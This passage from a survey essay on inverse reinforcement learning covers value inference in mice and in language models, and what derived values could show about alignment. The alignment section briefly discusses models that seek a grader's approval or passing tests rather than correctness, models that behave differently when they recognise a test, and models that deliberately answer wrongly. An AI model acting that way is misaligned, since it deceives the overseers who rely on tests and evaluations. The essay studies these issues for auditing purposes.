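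Suppose a mouse in the water-seeking state has a 90% chance of staying in it at each step and otherwise switches to exploring. A simple explanation is that thirst lasts until the mouse drinks. If an observer instead treated staying as a choice and used an even baseline, Todorov's formula would make seeking water worth ln 9 ≈ 2.2 more than exploring, which would suggest that the mouse enjoys being thirsty. Jha and colleagues also built a preference for few switches into their analysis, which could account for part of the 90%.

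The observer also can't tell whether the mouse is better off exploring or seeking water, because the mouse's moves determine each reward map only up to its own additive constant. Jha and colleagues set the lowest reward in each map to zero by convention. To infer values for the internal states, an observer would need a model of how the mouse can change them, such as by drinking, and a baseline for how thirst develops when the mouse doesn't drink.

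The model also assumes that the mouse plans as if its internal state will never change. A mouse that drinks before exploring because it expects to be thirsty later would break this assumption. The program would have to fit this behavior by making water rewarding to an exploring mouse.

### How much history to include

Choosing the states is also a problem for these models, because position alone doesn't determine what a mouse will do next. *Implications of hierarchical Markov models of behavior* (2026) notes that the state may have to include the animal's previous actions. In the maze, a mouse that has just drunk cannot get more water for 90 seconds, so its position at the water port doesn't determine whether it can get water there.

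In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025) added the mouse's previous location to the state and let the probability of switching goals depend on its current location. They first tested the method on a simulated agent in a 5 × 5 grid with known rewards. The agent alternated between going home and seeking water, and it got water only once per visit. Of the five models they compared, only the one with both additions recovered the rewards accurately.

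For the real mice, that model found maps for seeking water, going home and exploring. In the exploring map, on a scale from 0 to 1, leaving the water port scored 1.0 and staying there scored 0.4, which fits the 90-second limit. But reaching the port from elsewhere scored 0.7. This could mean that the port really attracts the mouse, or that the mouse is planning for its next thirst.

Adding a third and a fourth location improved the predictions further, so two locations were not a sufficient state. However, the inferred goals hardly changed, which suggests that they are stable when the history is lengthened. Longer histories also require more data. Two locations already give 127² = 16,129 combinations, although the walls of the maze rule out most of them.

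In another data set, of mice moving freely in an empty arena, the choice of states may have made history look unimportant. Each state was a type of movement, such as sniffing or grooming. Ke and colleagues kept the nine most common types and merged repeats, so that a bout of grooming counted as one step, however long it lasted. With these states, the models that used more history predicted worse. The researchers suggest that the merging may have blurred the timing, or that the mice's next movement may depend only on the present one.

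They also compared the inferred rewards with the release of dopamine, a chemical that neuroscientists associate with reward. The correlations for the five hidden modes ranged from 0.04 to 0.48. This is some of the only evidence from inside the animals, but it is hard to interpret because the inferred rewards depended on both the current movement and the next one. Potential shaping could therefore change the rewards and their correlations with dopamine without changing any predicted behaviour.

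### Testing against known rewards

With real mice, researchers can check a model's predictions but not the rewards it infers. Simulations show how reliably a model that predicts well also recovers accurate values. In *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026) replaced the fixed switching probabilities with a small neural network that keeps a running summary of the animal's history. They tested this model on a simulated agent that headed for a goal but became more likely to give up each time it hit a barrier.

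The model that best predicts an agent's moves does not always have the most accurate values. Sheng and colleagues' model predicted moves better than the alternatives, and it had the lowest error in values when the agent was giving up, 5.60 against 6.12 for a model with fixed switching probabilities and 6.74 for one with a single reward function. But when the agent was pursuing its goal, the single-reward model had a lower error than theirs, 2.06 against 2.40. Sheng and colleagues write that their model had the lowest error for both intentions, which does not match their detailed figures.

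Sheng and colleagues' model predicted held-out moves in the mouse recordings better than Ke and colleagues' model did. Its predictions kept improving as they increased the number of intentions from three to six, the most they tried. They chose three because the gains shrank and because three intentions were easy to name: seeking water, going home and exploring. They used four for recordings of human-controlled robot arms, although six again predicted better. The number of internal states therefore depends partly on the researchers' judgement of what makes a description useful.

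Wang, Ke and colleagues (2025) argue in *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* that animals blend several patterns of movement at once, as when a mouse sniffs while walking. Switching may therefore be the wrong description of their behavior. The paper's model builds rewards from a shared set of these patterns. In a 3 × 3 grid with nine known goals, the recovered rewards correlated with the true ones at 0.96.

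The researchers did not know the true rewards in the maze, so they used an earlier algorithm to divide the mice's paths into seeking water, going home and exploring, and inferred a reward function for each. Because these inferred rewards closely reproduced the mice's behaviour, the researchers treated them as "effective ground truth". The rewards produced by their shared patterns matched the most prominent parts of the inferred rewards, but both sets came from the same recordings and could share the same mistake. Moving the water or changing how thirsty the mice are would be a stronger test, because an accurate reward map should help predict where the mice go next.

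In *Inferring the evolving objectives that organize animal behavior*, Jha, Shi and colleagues (2026) allow rewards either to switch or to change gradually with experience. They found that mice hunting crickets switched between a few objectives, and they tracked how other mice's rewards changed as the mice learned a maze with cues. The models predicted held-out actions and generated long sequences of behaviour that resembled the real ones in important ways. The hunting mice did catch crickets, which is an outside check on at least one of the inferred objectives.

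## Language models: values from token probabilities and from activations

A researcher studying a mouse has to estimate its choice probabilities from a limited number of moves. A language model computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, and anyone who can run the model can read these probabilities exactly, even after texts the model would almost never write. This comes close to the unlimited data that Cao and colleagues' theorems assume, so most of the remaining uncertainty about the model's values comes from the ambiguity those theorems describe rather than from a shortage of data.

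### Writing as a series of choices

Writing can be treated as a decision problem in which the state is the text so far, including the prompt, and the action is the next token. Each action has only one possible outcome, because choosing a token adds it to the text. The discount factor is 1, and the response ends when the model generates an end token or reaches a maximum length.

For each token y that could follow a text s, the network computes a score q(s,y), known as a logit. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

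π(y|s) = exp[q(s,y)] / Σ exp[q(s,j)], summing over all tokens j.

This is the soft-optimal policy at a temperature of 1, with logits in place of Q-values. The value of a text is then V(s) = ln Σ exp[q(s,j)], and the soft Bellman equation becomes

q(s,y) = r(s,y) + V(s + y),

where s + y is the text with the new token added. If y is the end token, nothing follows and the last term is zero.

Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, show what this equation implies for whole responses. An energy-based model gives each complete response a score R and produces that response with a probability proportional to exp(R). A language model writes one token at a time, but Blondel and colleagues prove that either kind of model can be converted exactly into the other.

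For example, suppose the question "Is the shop open?" has only three possible answers. "Yes" has a score of 2, while "No" and "No, sorry" each have a score of 1. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 2.72, so the probabilities are 58%, 21% and 21%. A model that writes one token at a time first chooses between "Yes" and "No". To match these probabilities, the logit must be 2 for "Yes" and ln(2.72 + 2.72) = 1.69 for "No", because two answers begin with "No". After "No", the logits for stopping and for adding "sorry" must both be 1.

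Blondel and colleagues derive all this from the chain rule of probability, by which the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, without assuming that the model maximises anything. Any probability distribution that gives every response a nonzero probability satisfies the soft Bellman equation for some set of scores.

That limits what we can infer about planning from the result. In a plain-language summary for the conference ICML 2026, Blondel and colleagues write that a perfect next-word predictor is acting "as if it had planned out its entire response in advance". The "as if" is important because a program that picked each word from a table of common word pairs would satisfy the equation too. The reward ln π, which makes V zero everywhere, also explains the same choices.

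The result answers the objection that next-token training must produce a short-sighted model. The best possible next-token model reproduces the whole distribution of responses, so Blondel and colleagues attribute planning failures to the difficulty of reaching that optimum. In their tests on tiny models, where they could compute everything exactly, a next-token model and an energy-based model reached the same loss.

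Large models can only approximate the calculation. With 50,000 tokens to choose from, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token responses, and computing the first logit exactly from the scores means summing over all of them. If each logit is within ε of its ideal value, the KL divergence between the actual and ideal response distributions is at most 2Tε, where T is the maximum length. With errors of 0.01 and responses of 1,000 tokens, this limit is 20, so the two distributions could still be very different.

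### The constant that training leaves free

The conversion also works backwards, since subtracting V(s + y) from q(s,y) gives the reward for each token.

Blondel and colleagues prove that this map is one-to-one, so each set of logits corresponds to exactly one set of token rewards. But many sets of logits give the same probabilities, so a language model's probabilities don't determine a unique reward function. Adding a constant to all the next-token logits after a given text multiplies their exponentials by the same factor, which cancels in the softmax.

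Suppose the two logits after "No" are 6 and 6 instead of 1 and 1:

| | Logits of 1 and 1 | Logits of 6 and 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of stopping after "No" | 50% | 50% |
| V("No") | 1.69 | 6.69 |
| Reward for writing "No" | 0 | −5 |
| Reward for stopping after "No" | 1 | 6 |
| Total reward for answering "No" | 1 | 1 |

Both models write identical answers. The second appears to lose 5 for writing "No" and regain it with the next token, like the refundable deposit in the two-state example.

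Training doesn't determine the constant either. The training loss is −ln π for the token that actually came next. Its slope with respect to each logit is that token's predicted probability, with 1 subtracted for the token that came next. These slopes add up to zero, so the loss can raise some logits relative to others but doesn't favor any overall level. That level results from the network's design, starting weights and training settings. Some developers add a small penalty that keeps V near zero for numerical stability. If the penalty worked perfectly, V would be zero everywhere and carry no information, and every token's reward would be ln π.

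A condition at the end of the response does little to determine V. Blondel and colleagues fix the logits at the maximum length, where the model has to stop, but this determines V only for texts of that length. Both sets of logits in the table are also consistent with a value of zero after the response ends.

The total reward for a response is better determined. A constant added partway through cancels out of the total, as in the table's last row. Only a constant added at the prompt remains, and it raises the total equally for every response to that prompt. So if the model is soft-optimal and the observer knows the temperature, the probabilities determine the differences in total reward between responses to the same prompt.

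### Endogenous reward

In *Generalist Reward Models*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) apply the backward calculation to the logits of real language models and call the result the "endogenous reward". They hope it can replace reward models, which are separate networks trained on human preferences to score responses. Their argument starts from IQ-Learn, the method described earlier that searches for Q directly. In this setting, IQ-Learn searches for the Q that makes the recorded text most probable. Next-token training has the same objective, so a trained model's logits are a solution.

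They are *a* solution, and Li, Xu and colleagues accept that nobody could recover the true reward even with full knowledge of the policy of whoever wrote the text. They therefore use the endogenous reward only to compare responses to the same prompt. Adding it up over a response gives

α ln π(response | prompt) + V(prompt),

where α is the temperature. The second term is the same for every response, so the method simply prefers whichever response the model was more likely to write.

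If the people who wrote the training text were soft-optimal for the reward the observer cares about, a better response is by definition a more probable one. But people also write down popular misconceptions, often more frequently than obscure truths, so a more probable response isn't always better. Li, Xu and colleagues warn that a model trained on its own endogenous reward could amplify its biases.

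They also prove that a model close to the writers' policy will give similar preferences between responses, but the guarantee is weak for long responses. The difference in preference probabilities is at most αHε/2, where α is the temperature, H is the response length in tokens, and ε is the model's largest error in any log-probability. At a temperature of 1 and a length of 1,000 tokens, an ε of 0.002 raises this limit to 1, which is the largest possible difference between two probabilities.

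The experiments are therefore more informative than the guarantee. RM-Bench tests whether a reward model can pick the better of two responses. The method averaged 70.2% using probabilities from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, compared with 70.1% for the best of four reward models trained on preference data. A baseline that asked Qwen whether each response was correct and used the probability of "Yes" as the score averaged 64.6%.

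The method scored 91.2% on safety and 84.7% on chat, but only 56.7% on maths and 53.2% on code, where guessing would score 50%. It scored 49.4% on the pairs that the benchmark classes as hard. The result doesn't show that next-token prediction alone produces a good judge of responses. Developers have usually trained an "instruct" model to give the kinds of responses that people prefer, so its probabilities may reflect that training.

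The preferences also changed with the prompt. In another test, Li, Xu and colleagues gave the model descriptions of what people in different fields prefer. The method agreed with the academic preferences 76.9% of the time when the model was given the academic description, but only 30.4% of the time when it was given the entertainment description. This flexibility is useful to a developer, but for an observer who wants to know what the model values, it means that the inferred reward depends on both the model and its prompt.

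Li, Xu and colleagues then used the endogenous reward of Qwen2.5-Math-7B to train it further, and its average score on five maths benchmarks rose from 33.0% to 38.8%. They attribute the improvement to a reduction in imitation errors, which build up over a response because one odd token makes the next more likely to be odd. They prove that the bound on the model's shortfall grows with the square of the response length under imitation, but only in proportion to the length after training on the reward.

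A simpler possible explanation for the gain is that training reduced rambling. The reward is the log-probability of the response plus a constant, so training on it concentrates the model on the responses it already found most probable. In the paper's example, the original model drifted into nonsense and Python code. The paper compares the trained model only with the original, so we can't tell from the gain whether the endogenous reward was better than some other reward that discourages rambling. The paper also shows that a second round of training would achieve nothing, because the trained model is already optimal for the reward it was given.

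### Fine-tuning as inverse Q-learning

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, make a similar argument about supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train a model to reproduce example responses. Let s₀ be the prompt and s₁, s₂ and so on the text after each token. For one example response, the quantity that IQ-Learn maximises is

Σ [q(s_t, y_t) − V(s_{t+1})] − V(s₀), summing over the tokens of the response.

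If V is zero after the last token, the terms can be regrouped so that each V is paired with the logit from the same text:

Σ [q(s_t, y_t) − V(s_t)] = Σ ln π(y_t|s_t).

The right-hand side is the log-probability of the example, which fine-tuning maximises. So fine-tuning is a special case of IRL, and the fine-tuned model defines a reward for every token. But the regrouping also removes every separate V from the objective, so fine-tuning can't determine the individual values. Li, Vu and colleagues correctly describe the reward as unique up to potential shaping, which leaves the value of every unfinished text undetermined. They also prove a bound on the error in the reward, but the proof requires a penalty on rewards that this equivalence omits.

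In practice they drop V and start from ln π. A log-probability is never positive, so each extra token lowers the total, and a model trained to maximise it would learn to write short responses. To prevent this, they subtract the log-probability that the same model gave the token halfway through fine-tuning:

reward = ln π(fine-tuned) − ln π(half-trained).

A token gets a high reward if the second half of fine-tuning made it more probable. In one example, a worker earns $10 an hour and 1.2 times as much for five hours of overtime. When the researchers changed the 1.2 in a correct solution to 2.2, the wrong digit got a low reward, while the rewards of most other tokens barely changed.

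They fine-tuned four models on 100,000 examples and then trained them on this reward, using the same prompts. GPT-4o, acting as judge, chose the responses of the reward-trained models over those of the models that were only fine-tuned 55% to 67% of the time, depending on the model and the benchmark. This is good evidence that the difference between two stages of training contains a usable signal, although it depends on another language model's judgments.

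Without the half-trained model for comparison, the win rates fell to between 40% and 51%, so training on ln π alone mostly made the models worse. Results were best with a comparison model from about halfway through training. Li, Vu and colleagues suggest that earlier models are too weak and later ones too similar to the finished model. They chose the midpoint because it worked well. That is a reasonable way to choose a training signal, but it doesn't make the midpoint the right baseline for inferring values.

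They also tested a version that kept V, and it had lower win rates than the full method in all 12 comparisons. They conclude that V is noisy, as we would expect if training leaves its level free. However, their formula for this version doesn't include a half-trained model. If they ran it that way, it is fairer to compare it with ln π alone, which it outperformed all 12 times. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether V is useful.

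### A baseline that the observer knows

The difference between two log-probabilities is also the left side of Todorov's formula for linearly solvable problems, ln(u/p). The main difficulty with that formula was that nobody can usually observe the baseline p. Language models are an exception when developers train them by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The developers start from an existing model, called the reference model, and maximise

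average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ reference model),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The reference model is the baseline because the developers penalised departures from it, and anyone who has a copy can read off its probabilities. As Blondel and colleagues explain, the best possible model gives each response a probability proportional to its probability under the reference model times exp(R/β). Rearranging gives the reward:

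R(response) = β ln [π(response) / π_ref(response)] + a constant for each prompt.

Suppose training changed the answers to the question about the shop as follows:

| Answer | Reference model | Trained model | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 50% | 25% | −0.69 |
| No | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| No, sorry | 25% | 50% | 0.69 |

"No, sorry" then had a reward 1.39β higher than "Yes". If the developers used a β of 0.1, the difference is 0.14. An observer who doesn't know β can still rank the responses by reward and recover the relative sizes of the differences.

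Because each prompt has its own constant, the observer can't compare rewards across prompts. A polite answer to one question might have earned more or less than a correct answer to another. The log-ratios cover only what this stage of training changed. If both models flatter the user equally often, flattery has a log-ratio of zero, even if both do it often. The formula also assumes that training reached the optimum, but real training stops earlier, and the network can only approximate the best policy.

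### Why unfinished texts are harder to value

In Todorov's model, an observer links comparisons through states that have more than one possible predecessor. Comparisons between texts cannot be linked this way because each text contains its whole history, so "No, sorry" can only follow "No". Blondel and colleagues describe the resulting structure as a prefix tree, in which every text has exactly one parent.

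In the example, the trained model starts with "No" 75% of the time and the reference model 50% of the time, so the formula gives V("No") − V("Yes") = ln(0.75/0.5) − ln(0.25/0.5) = 1.10, in units of β. It also makes adding "sorry" worth 0.69 more than stopping after "No". But these two comparisons don't determine how the values at one step relate to those at the next. If reaching "No" carried a penalty of 10, and both ways of finishing were worth 10 more, the model would write the same answers. If token rewards can depend on the next token, even the comparison between "Yes" and "No" is undetermined.

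The observer can close these gaps by assuming that all the reward comes at the end of the response. The value of an unfinished text is then

V(text so far) = V(prompt) + β ln [π(text so far) / π_ref(text so far)].

For "No", this is 0.41β above the value of the prompt. The assumption is often realistic, since developers frequently score only the finished response, but we can't confirm it from the probabilities. Blondel and colleagues note that moving any score for a whole response to its last token doesn't change the model's behaviour.

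The tree also removes the main defence against the charge of circularity, which was that different predecessors can imply conflicting values for the same states. Each state in a tree has only one predecessor, so no comparison can contradict another. Any two models that can write the same texts therefore fit the formula perfectly. If someone damaged a model by adding random noise to its weights, the log-ratio would still give a reward for which the damaged model was optimal.

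A test of these values therefore needs evidence from outside the probabilities. One such test is whether the log-ratio can identify promising steps in a model that developers trained to give correct answers. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou used MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. They had three models write four candidates for each paragraph of a solution and kept the highest-scoring candidate. If all the reward comes at the end and training reached its optimum, the log-ratio should be an ideal score.

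Solutions built with the log-ratio were correct 63.5% of the time on average, against 66.1% for random choices, and the log-ratio didn't beat random choice on any of the three models. This doesn't refute the mathematics, since real training falls short of the optimum and one of the models was a general assistant whose training had other aims. But it is a good reason to check log-ratios partway through a response before treating them as values.

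An observer could also try to restore the missing links by treating different texts as the same state. Blondel and colleagues point out that this happens automatically when a text is longer than the model can read at once, because the model can't distinguish texts that differ only in the part it can no longer read. Modern models can read such long texts that this rarely matters. Merging texts with the same meaning, such as two orders of adding the same numbers, would make the formula testable again, but the observer would have to show that the differences between the merged texts don't affect what the model does next.

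### Value neurons

Besides outputting token probabilities, the network might contain an estimate of how well things are going. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou looked for one in the hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token. They call each number a neuron.

A small network, called a probe, learned to predict from the hidden state whether the model's final answer would be correct. The value here is an ordinary expected reward, so if the model would solve the problem in 3 out of 10 continuations from a certain point, the value at that point is 0.3. It doesn't include an entropy bonus and isn't necessarily related to the V computed from logits.

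The probe learned by temporal differences, a standard method in reinforcement learning. Training reduced the squared difference between each forecast and the forecast at the next token, and between the last forecast and the result, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

The researchers then removed the probe's inputs, starting with those it weighted least. They tested the probe on the prompt alone and measured its accuracy as the chance that it gave a higher forecast to a problem the model went on to solve than to one it failed. This accuracy hardly changed even when less than 1% of the neurons remained. They found the same pattern in several families of models and on tests of maths, science, coding and following instructions.

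The forecasts were modestly accurate, averaging 0.67 across four models and two benchmarks, where guessing would give 0.5. The researchers reported the value neurons' results at whichever level of pruning worked best. Question length alone gave 0.62, and for the smallest model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, it did better than the value neurons on both benchmarks. At this stage, the probe may therefore be partly detecting surface signs of a hard question. By the end of the response, accuracy was mostly above 0.8.

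To find out whether the model uses these neurons, the researchers set the top 1% of them to zero in one layer at a time of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Its original score on MATH500 was 75.2%:

| Layer | Value neurons set to zero | Random neurons set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% |

Removing neurons selected in the same way for predicting the next token had almost no effect, so the selection procedure alone doesn't explain the damage. In layer 2, removing the value neurons also lowered scores on two other reasoning tests, by 40 and 16 points. Scores on two tests of factual recall changed by less than 4 points, one up and one down.

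Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou call this evidence preliminary and name two other possible explanations. A probe trained on a different set of responses might have selected different neurons. The selected neurons might also overlap with the few that have unusually large activations, and removing those could disrupt the model whatever they represent. In layer 2, removing any of four kinds of neurons and weights that earlier research had found to be unusually large or influential left the score on MATH500 between 65.8% and 76.0%, so unusual size is unlikely to account for the whole effect.

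Their comparison with factual recall does not rule out general damage that builds up from token to token. Such damage would appear mainly in the reasoning tests, because a worked solution is usually much longer than a factual answer. The score of 1.2% in layer 5 also suggests a general breakdown, because a model that had lost only its estimate of its own progress should still solve some easy problems.

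They also looked for neurons that respond to changes in the forecast, and named them after dopamine neurons, whose activity in animals signals that a reward is better or worse than expected. They ran the model repeatedly from the end of each paragraph to estimate the model's chance of success. If a paragraph raised this chance from 30% to 80%, its prediction error was +0.5. A second probe learned to predict the larger errors from the hidden states, and again needed only a small fraction of the neurons. One neuron in layer 5 peaked when the model found a key step and dipped when it made a mistake.

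This probe also performed best in the test of candidate paragraphs. Solutions built with it were correct 72.3% of the time, compared with 67.3% when the model estimated the probability that each candidate was correct. The hidden states therefore contain information about progress that the log-ratio between the trained and original models did not capture.

### Forecasting success and seeking it

Neither probe can identify the model's goal, because the researchers chose correctness as the reward. If they had instead given a reward of 1 for wrong answers and 0 for correct ones, the value at each point would be one minus the old value. The same probe could predict this new value from the same neurons if its output were subtracted from one, and the neurons would then appear to encode the value of answering incorrectly.

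A model that was deliberately giving wrong answers might also have hidden states that predict whether its answer will be correct, since it would have to compute the right answer to avoid it. Setting neurons to zero can show that they are necessary for solving problems, but not that the model values solving them. A student who is indifferent to a test still needs to notice mistakes to fix them.

An observer could infer the reward, instead of choosing it, by applying Todorov's formula to the hidden states. The observer would sort the states into groups, count how often each group follows each other group in the trained model and in its reference model, and compare the two. Unlike texts, groups can recur and have many predecessors, so the comparisons could be inconsistent with one another, which would make the formula testable.

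However, the hidden state at one token is not a complete state. When the network processes the next token, it also uses what it computed for earlier ones, so two moments in the same group could have different futures. Training may also change what a pattern of activity represents, so the same group could mean different things in the two models. The observer could avoid that problem by running both models' texts through the reference model and grouping only its hidden states. The groups would then be comparable, but they would describe how the reference model processes the trained model's text and leave out the trained model's own internal states.

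## What derived values could show about alignment

Suppose an observer has solved these problems and derived a value function for an AI system from its transitions. The states with high values are ones the developers want, and the states with low values are ones they fear. Whether this makes the system aligned depends on what "aligned" means. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, define it by behaviour. Let R be a human's reward function, V\*(x) the largest total reward under R that any policy could expect from state x, and V^π(x) the total that the system's own policy π would earn from there. The system is aligned to within ε if

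V\*(x) − V^π(x) ≤ ε in every state x,

and exactly aligned if ε is zero.

This definition covers every state, including those in which nobody has watched the system. Derived values matter for alignment because they might predict what the system will do there. An argument from derived values to alignment needs five premises:

1. The observed states cover the situations that matter.
2. The observer's model of how the system chooses is right.
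3. Every value function that fits the record agrees on safety-relevant behaviour.
4. The derived values play a causal role in the system.
5. They persist under further training.

If all five are true and the derived values match what the human wants, the system should act well in the situations that matter, both now and after its next round of training.

### Situations missing from the record

An observer who had seen a system act in every situation wouldn't need to know its values, because they would already know how it behaves. So the first premise has to mean that the observed situations are varied enough to determine what the system will do in the others.

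Different goals can produce the same behavior. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a well-known program that learned to run to the right through a video game instead of collecting the coin it was rewarded for. As long as the coin is always at the right-hand end, both goals lead to the same behavior. Language models have a similar problem with their grader, the automated process that scores their outputs during training. A model whose goal is the grader's approval acts just like one whose goal is what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards what they intend. The two models differ when the grader is mistaken or absent, and those cases matter most for safety.

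Brown and colleagues show that a tester who can only ask a robot what it would do can't verify exact alignment. One difficulty is that the robot can take a bad action so rarely that no finite number of questions is sure to reveal it.

A tester who can build new environments is better able to check alignment. Brown and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, watching a robot in two carefully constructed environments is enough to verify its alignment across an infinite family of them. Their analysis assumes that the robot always acts optimally for some reward, and that this reward is a weighted sum of features the tester knows. Nobody knows such a list of features for a language model. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently than it does in ordinary use.

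### Small errors in the model of choice

If the agent's rule for choosing differs slightly from the one the observer assumes, the inferred reward may be slightly or completely wrong. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) worked out when each occurs.

Skalse and Abate first needed a way to measure how different two rewards are. Comparing the numbers directly is misleading, because multiplying a reward by 1,000 changes the numbers a great deal but doesn't change how it ranks policies, while a tiny reward and its negative are numerically close but rank policies in opposite orders. Their measure, STARC, removes from each reward everything that can't affect the ranking, such as potential shaping, then scales what remains to a standard size and takes half the distance between the results. The score is 0 if the two rewards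 rank all policies alike, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. If the score is small, someone who optimises the inferred reward can't lose much of the real reward.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), an earlier paper by Skalse and Abate, showed that assuming the wrong temperature, a common error, doesn't change the inferred ranking. But any error in the discount factor, however small, can lead to a distance of about 0.5 if the agent's actions affect what happens next.

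For example, suppose an agent in state A can go straight to C for no reward, or go through B. The step from A to B has a reward of −889, and the step from B to C has a reward of 1,000. With a discount factor of 0.89, going through B is worth −889 + 0.89 × 1,000 = 1. At a temperature of 1, the agent goes through B 73% of the time.

An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 will also conclude that the route through B is worth 1. Rewards of −899 and 1,000 fit this conclusion, because −899 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 1. But the agent's real discount factor is 0.89. This difference of 0.01 makes the route worth −9 under the same rewards, so an agent that had them would have the opposite preference and almost always go straight to C.

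Errors about the transition probabilities can be just as damaging. In a version of Skalse and Abate's example, an agent moves around a slippery grid. When it tries to go right, it is equally likely to move straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. Suppose its reward is −1 for moving straight right and 2 for either diagonal. Trying to go right then earns 1 on average, so the agent keeps doing it. An observer who thinks the grid isn't slippery will infer that the agent likes moving straight right, even though that is the only one of the three outcomes with a negative reward.

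Small errors in the observed policy can also reverse the inferred preference. If an agent chooses the first of two equally available actions 50.1% of the time, it slightly prefers that action, but at 49.9% it slightly prefers the other. The observer can't solve this by ruling out very small rewards, because a large deposit and refund, as described earlier, can make any reward large without changing the agent's choices.

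These examples look contrived, and the observer in the first one could have inferred a simpler reward of 1 for entering B and nothing afterwards, which gives the right preference at both discount factors. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their analysis is worst-case, so a single bad pair of rewards is enough for a method to fail. They suggest restricting the possible rewards, for instance to simple ones, but this helps only if the agent's real reward fits the restriction.

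The theorems show that a nearly correct model of choice doesn't by itself guarantee accurate inferred rewards. Any guarantee has to come from an assumption about which rewards are plausible. The theorems don't show that inferred rewards are usually wrong. The lack of a guarantee therefore matters less to someone who wants a program to imitate a driver, and can test it on the road and accept some risk, than to someone who wants to rule out a dangerous goal and must consider the worst case.

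This problem is smaller for language models that only write text, because the observer knows the transition probabilities exactly. That advantage disappears when the model uses tools or talks to people, or when the observer studies hidden states and has to estimate a baseline.

### Two rewards that fit the same record

Even with a correct model of choice, several rewards can fit. Suppose a language model writes code and an automatic test checks it. In every recorded case the test was sound, so correct code passed and wrong code failed. One candidate reward gives 4 for correct code, and the other gives 4 for code that passes:

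| Test | Code | Result | Reward for correctness | Reward for passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Correct | Passes | 4 | 4 |
| Sound | Wrong | Fails | 0 | 0 |
| Faulty | Correct | Fails | 4 | 0 |
| Faulty | Wrong | Passes | 0 | 4 |

At a temperature of 1, both rewards predict correct code 98% of the time when the test is sound. When the test is faulty, the first still predicts 98%, but the second predicts 2%.

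An observer who reports only the best-fitting reward would have to pick one of these arbitrarily. With Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, the observer instead calculates how probable each reward is. The observer gives each reward a prior probability, multiplies it by the probability of the recorded choices under that reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the two rewards start at 50% each, they are still at 50% after a thousand sound tests, because they predict the choices on those tests equally well. The observer would then report that the chance of correct code under a faulty test is equally likely to be 98% or 2%.

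This is more useful for an audit than a single reward because it shows which experiment to run. If the model writes correct code even once when the test is faulty, the probability of the first reward rises to 98%.

The reported range is only as reliable as the list of candidates, though. If the model's real goal is to write short code and the list omits that goal, the observer can become very confident in a wrong answer. The prior matters most when the data don't favor any candidate. An observer who started out 90% confident that the goal was correctness would still be 90% confident after the thousand sound tests, and might mistake that figure for a result of the tests.

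Brown and colleagues approach the same problem by asking which rewards a tester should accept. They require every policy that is optimal under the robot's reward to be optimal under the human's too. Requiring only that the desired policy be optimal under the robot's reward would be too weak, because a reward of zero everywhere meets that condition. The reward for passing tests meets their requirement as long as all tests are sound, but not once some are faulty.

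They prove that a short and exact test exists for a robot that acts optimally and shares known features with the tester, if the tester can ask for any one of the weights in the robot's reward, the rewards of particular states, the values of states and actions, or which of two trajectories the robot prefers. In the coding example, one question about the two faulty-test outcomes would be enough.

Values derived from a record of the robot's actions can't replace the robot's answers, because they tell an observer nothing about the robot beyond that record and the assumptions used to interpret it. If the robot's alignment can't be verified from its actions alone, calculating values from those actions won't change that. Asking a language model about its preferences does produce new evidence, but only about what the model writes when asked, and Brown and colleagues' proof requires the answers to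 be true.

### Recovering a known training goal

Researchers can check an inferred reward against the real one if they trained the model themselves. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to train two small language models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, to write less toxic text, with a toxicity classifier supplying the reward. They then tried to recover that reward from what the models wrote.

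The method treated non-toxic outputs from the trained model as expert behaviour and toxic outputs from the original model as the alternative. It searched for a reward that scored the expert outputs higher by a clear margin, with a doubled penalty when the toxic outputs scored higher. The reward was a weighted sum of the numbers in the model's hidden representation of each text.

The recovered rewards separated toxic from non-toxic sentences with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger. Joselowitz and colleagues also retrained the original models with them. On a standard set of prompts, 12.4% of the smaller model's responses were toxic before reinforcement learning, 6.7% after training on the real reward, and 6.2% after training on the recovered one. The larger model's rates were 23.7%, 22.2% and 22.3%. So the recovered rewards were about as useful for training as the real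 one, although the larger model's rate changed too little under either reward to be much of a test.

The accuracy figures are weaker evidence of recovery than they seem. Both recovered rewards classified sentences slightly better than the real reward did. A perfect copy would have made the same mistakes as the original, so the higher accuracy means that each recovered reward disagrees with the real one on some sentences. In a simpler task, where a model completed sentences with an adjective, the rank correlation between the recovered and real rewards was 0.40, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

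Joselowitz and colleagues had also sorted the examples into toxic and non-toxic before fitting the reward, so the method started with the distinction it was meant to find. Even so, the result depended partly on the trained model. When the original training had gone badly, accuracy for the smaller model fell to 50%, no better than guessing.

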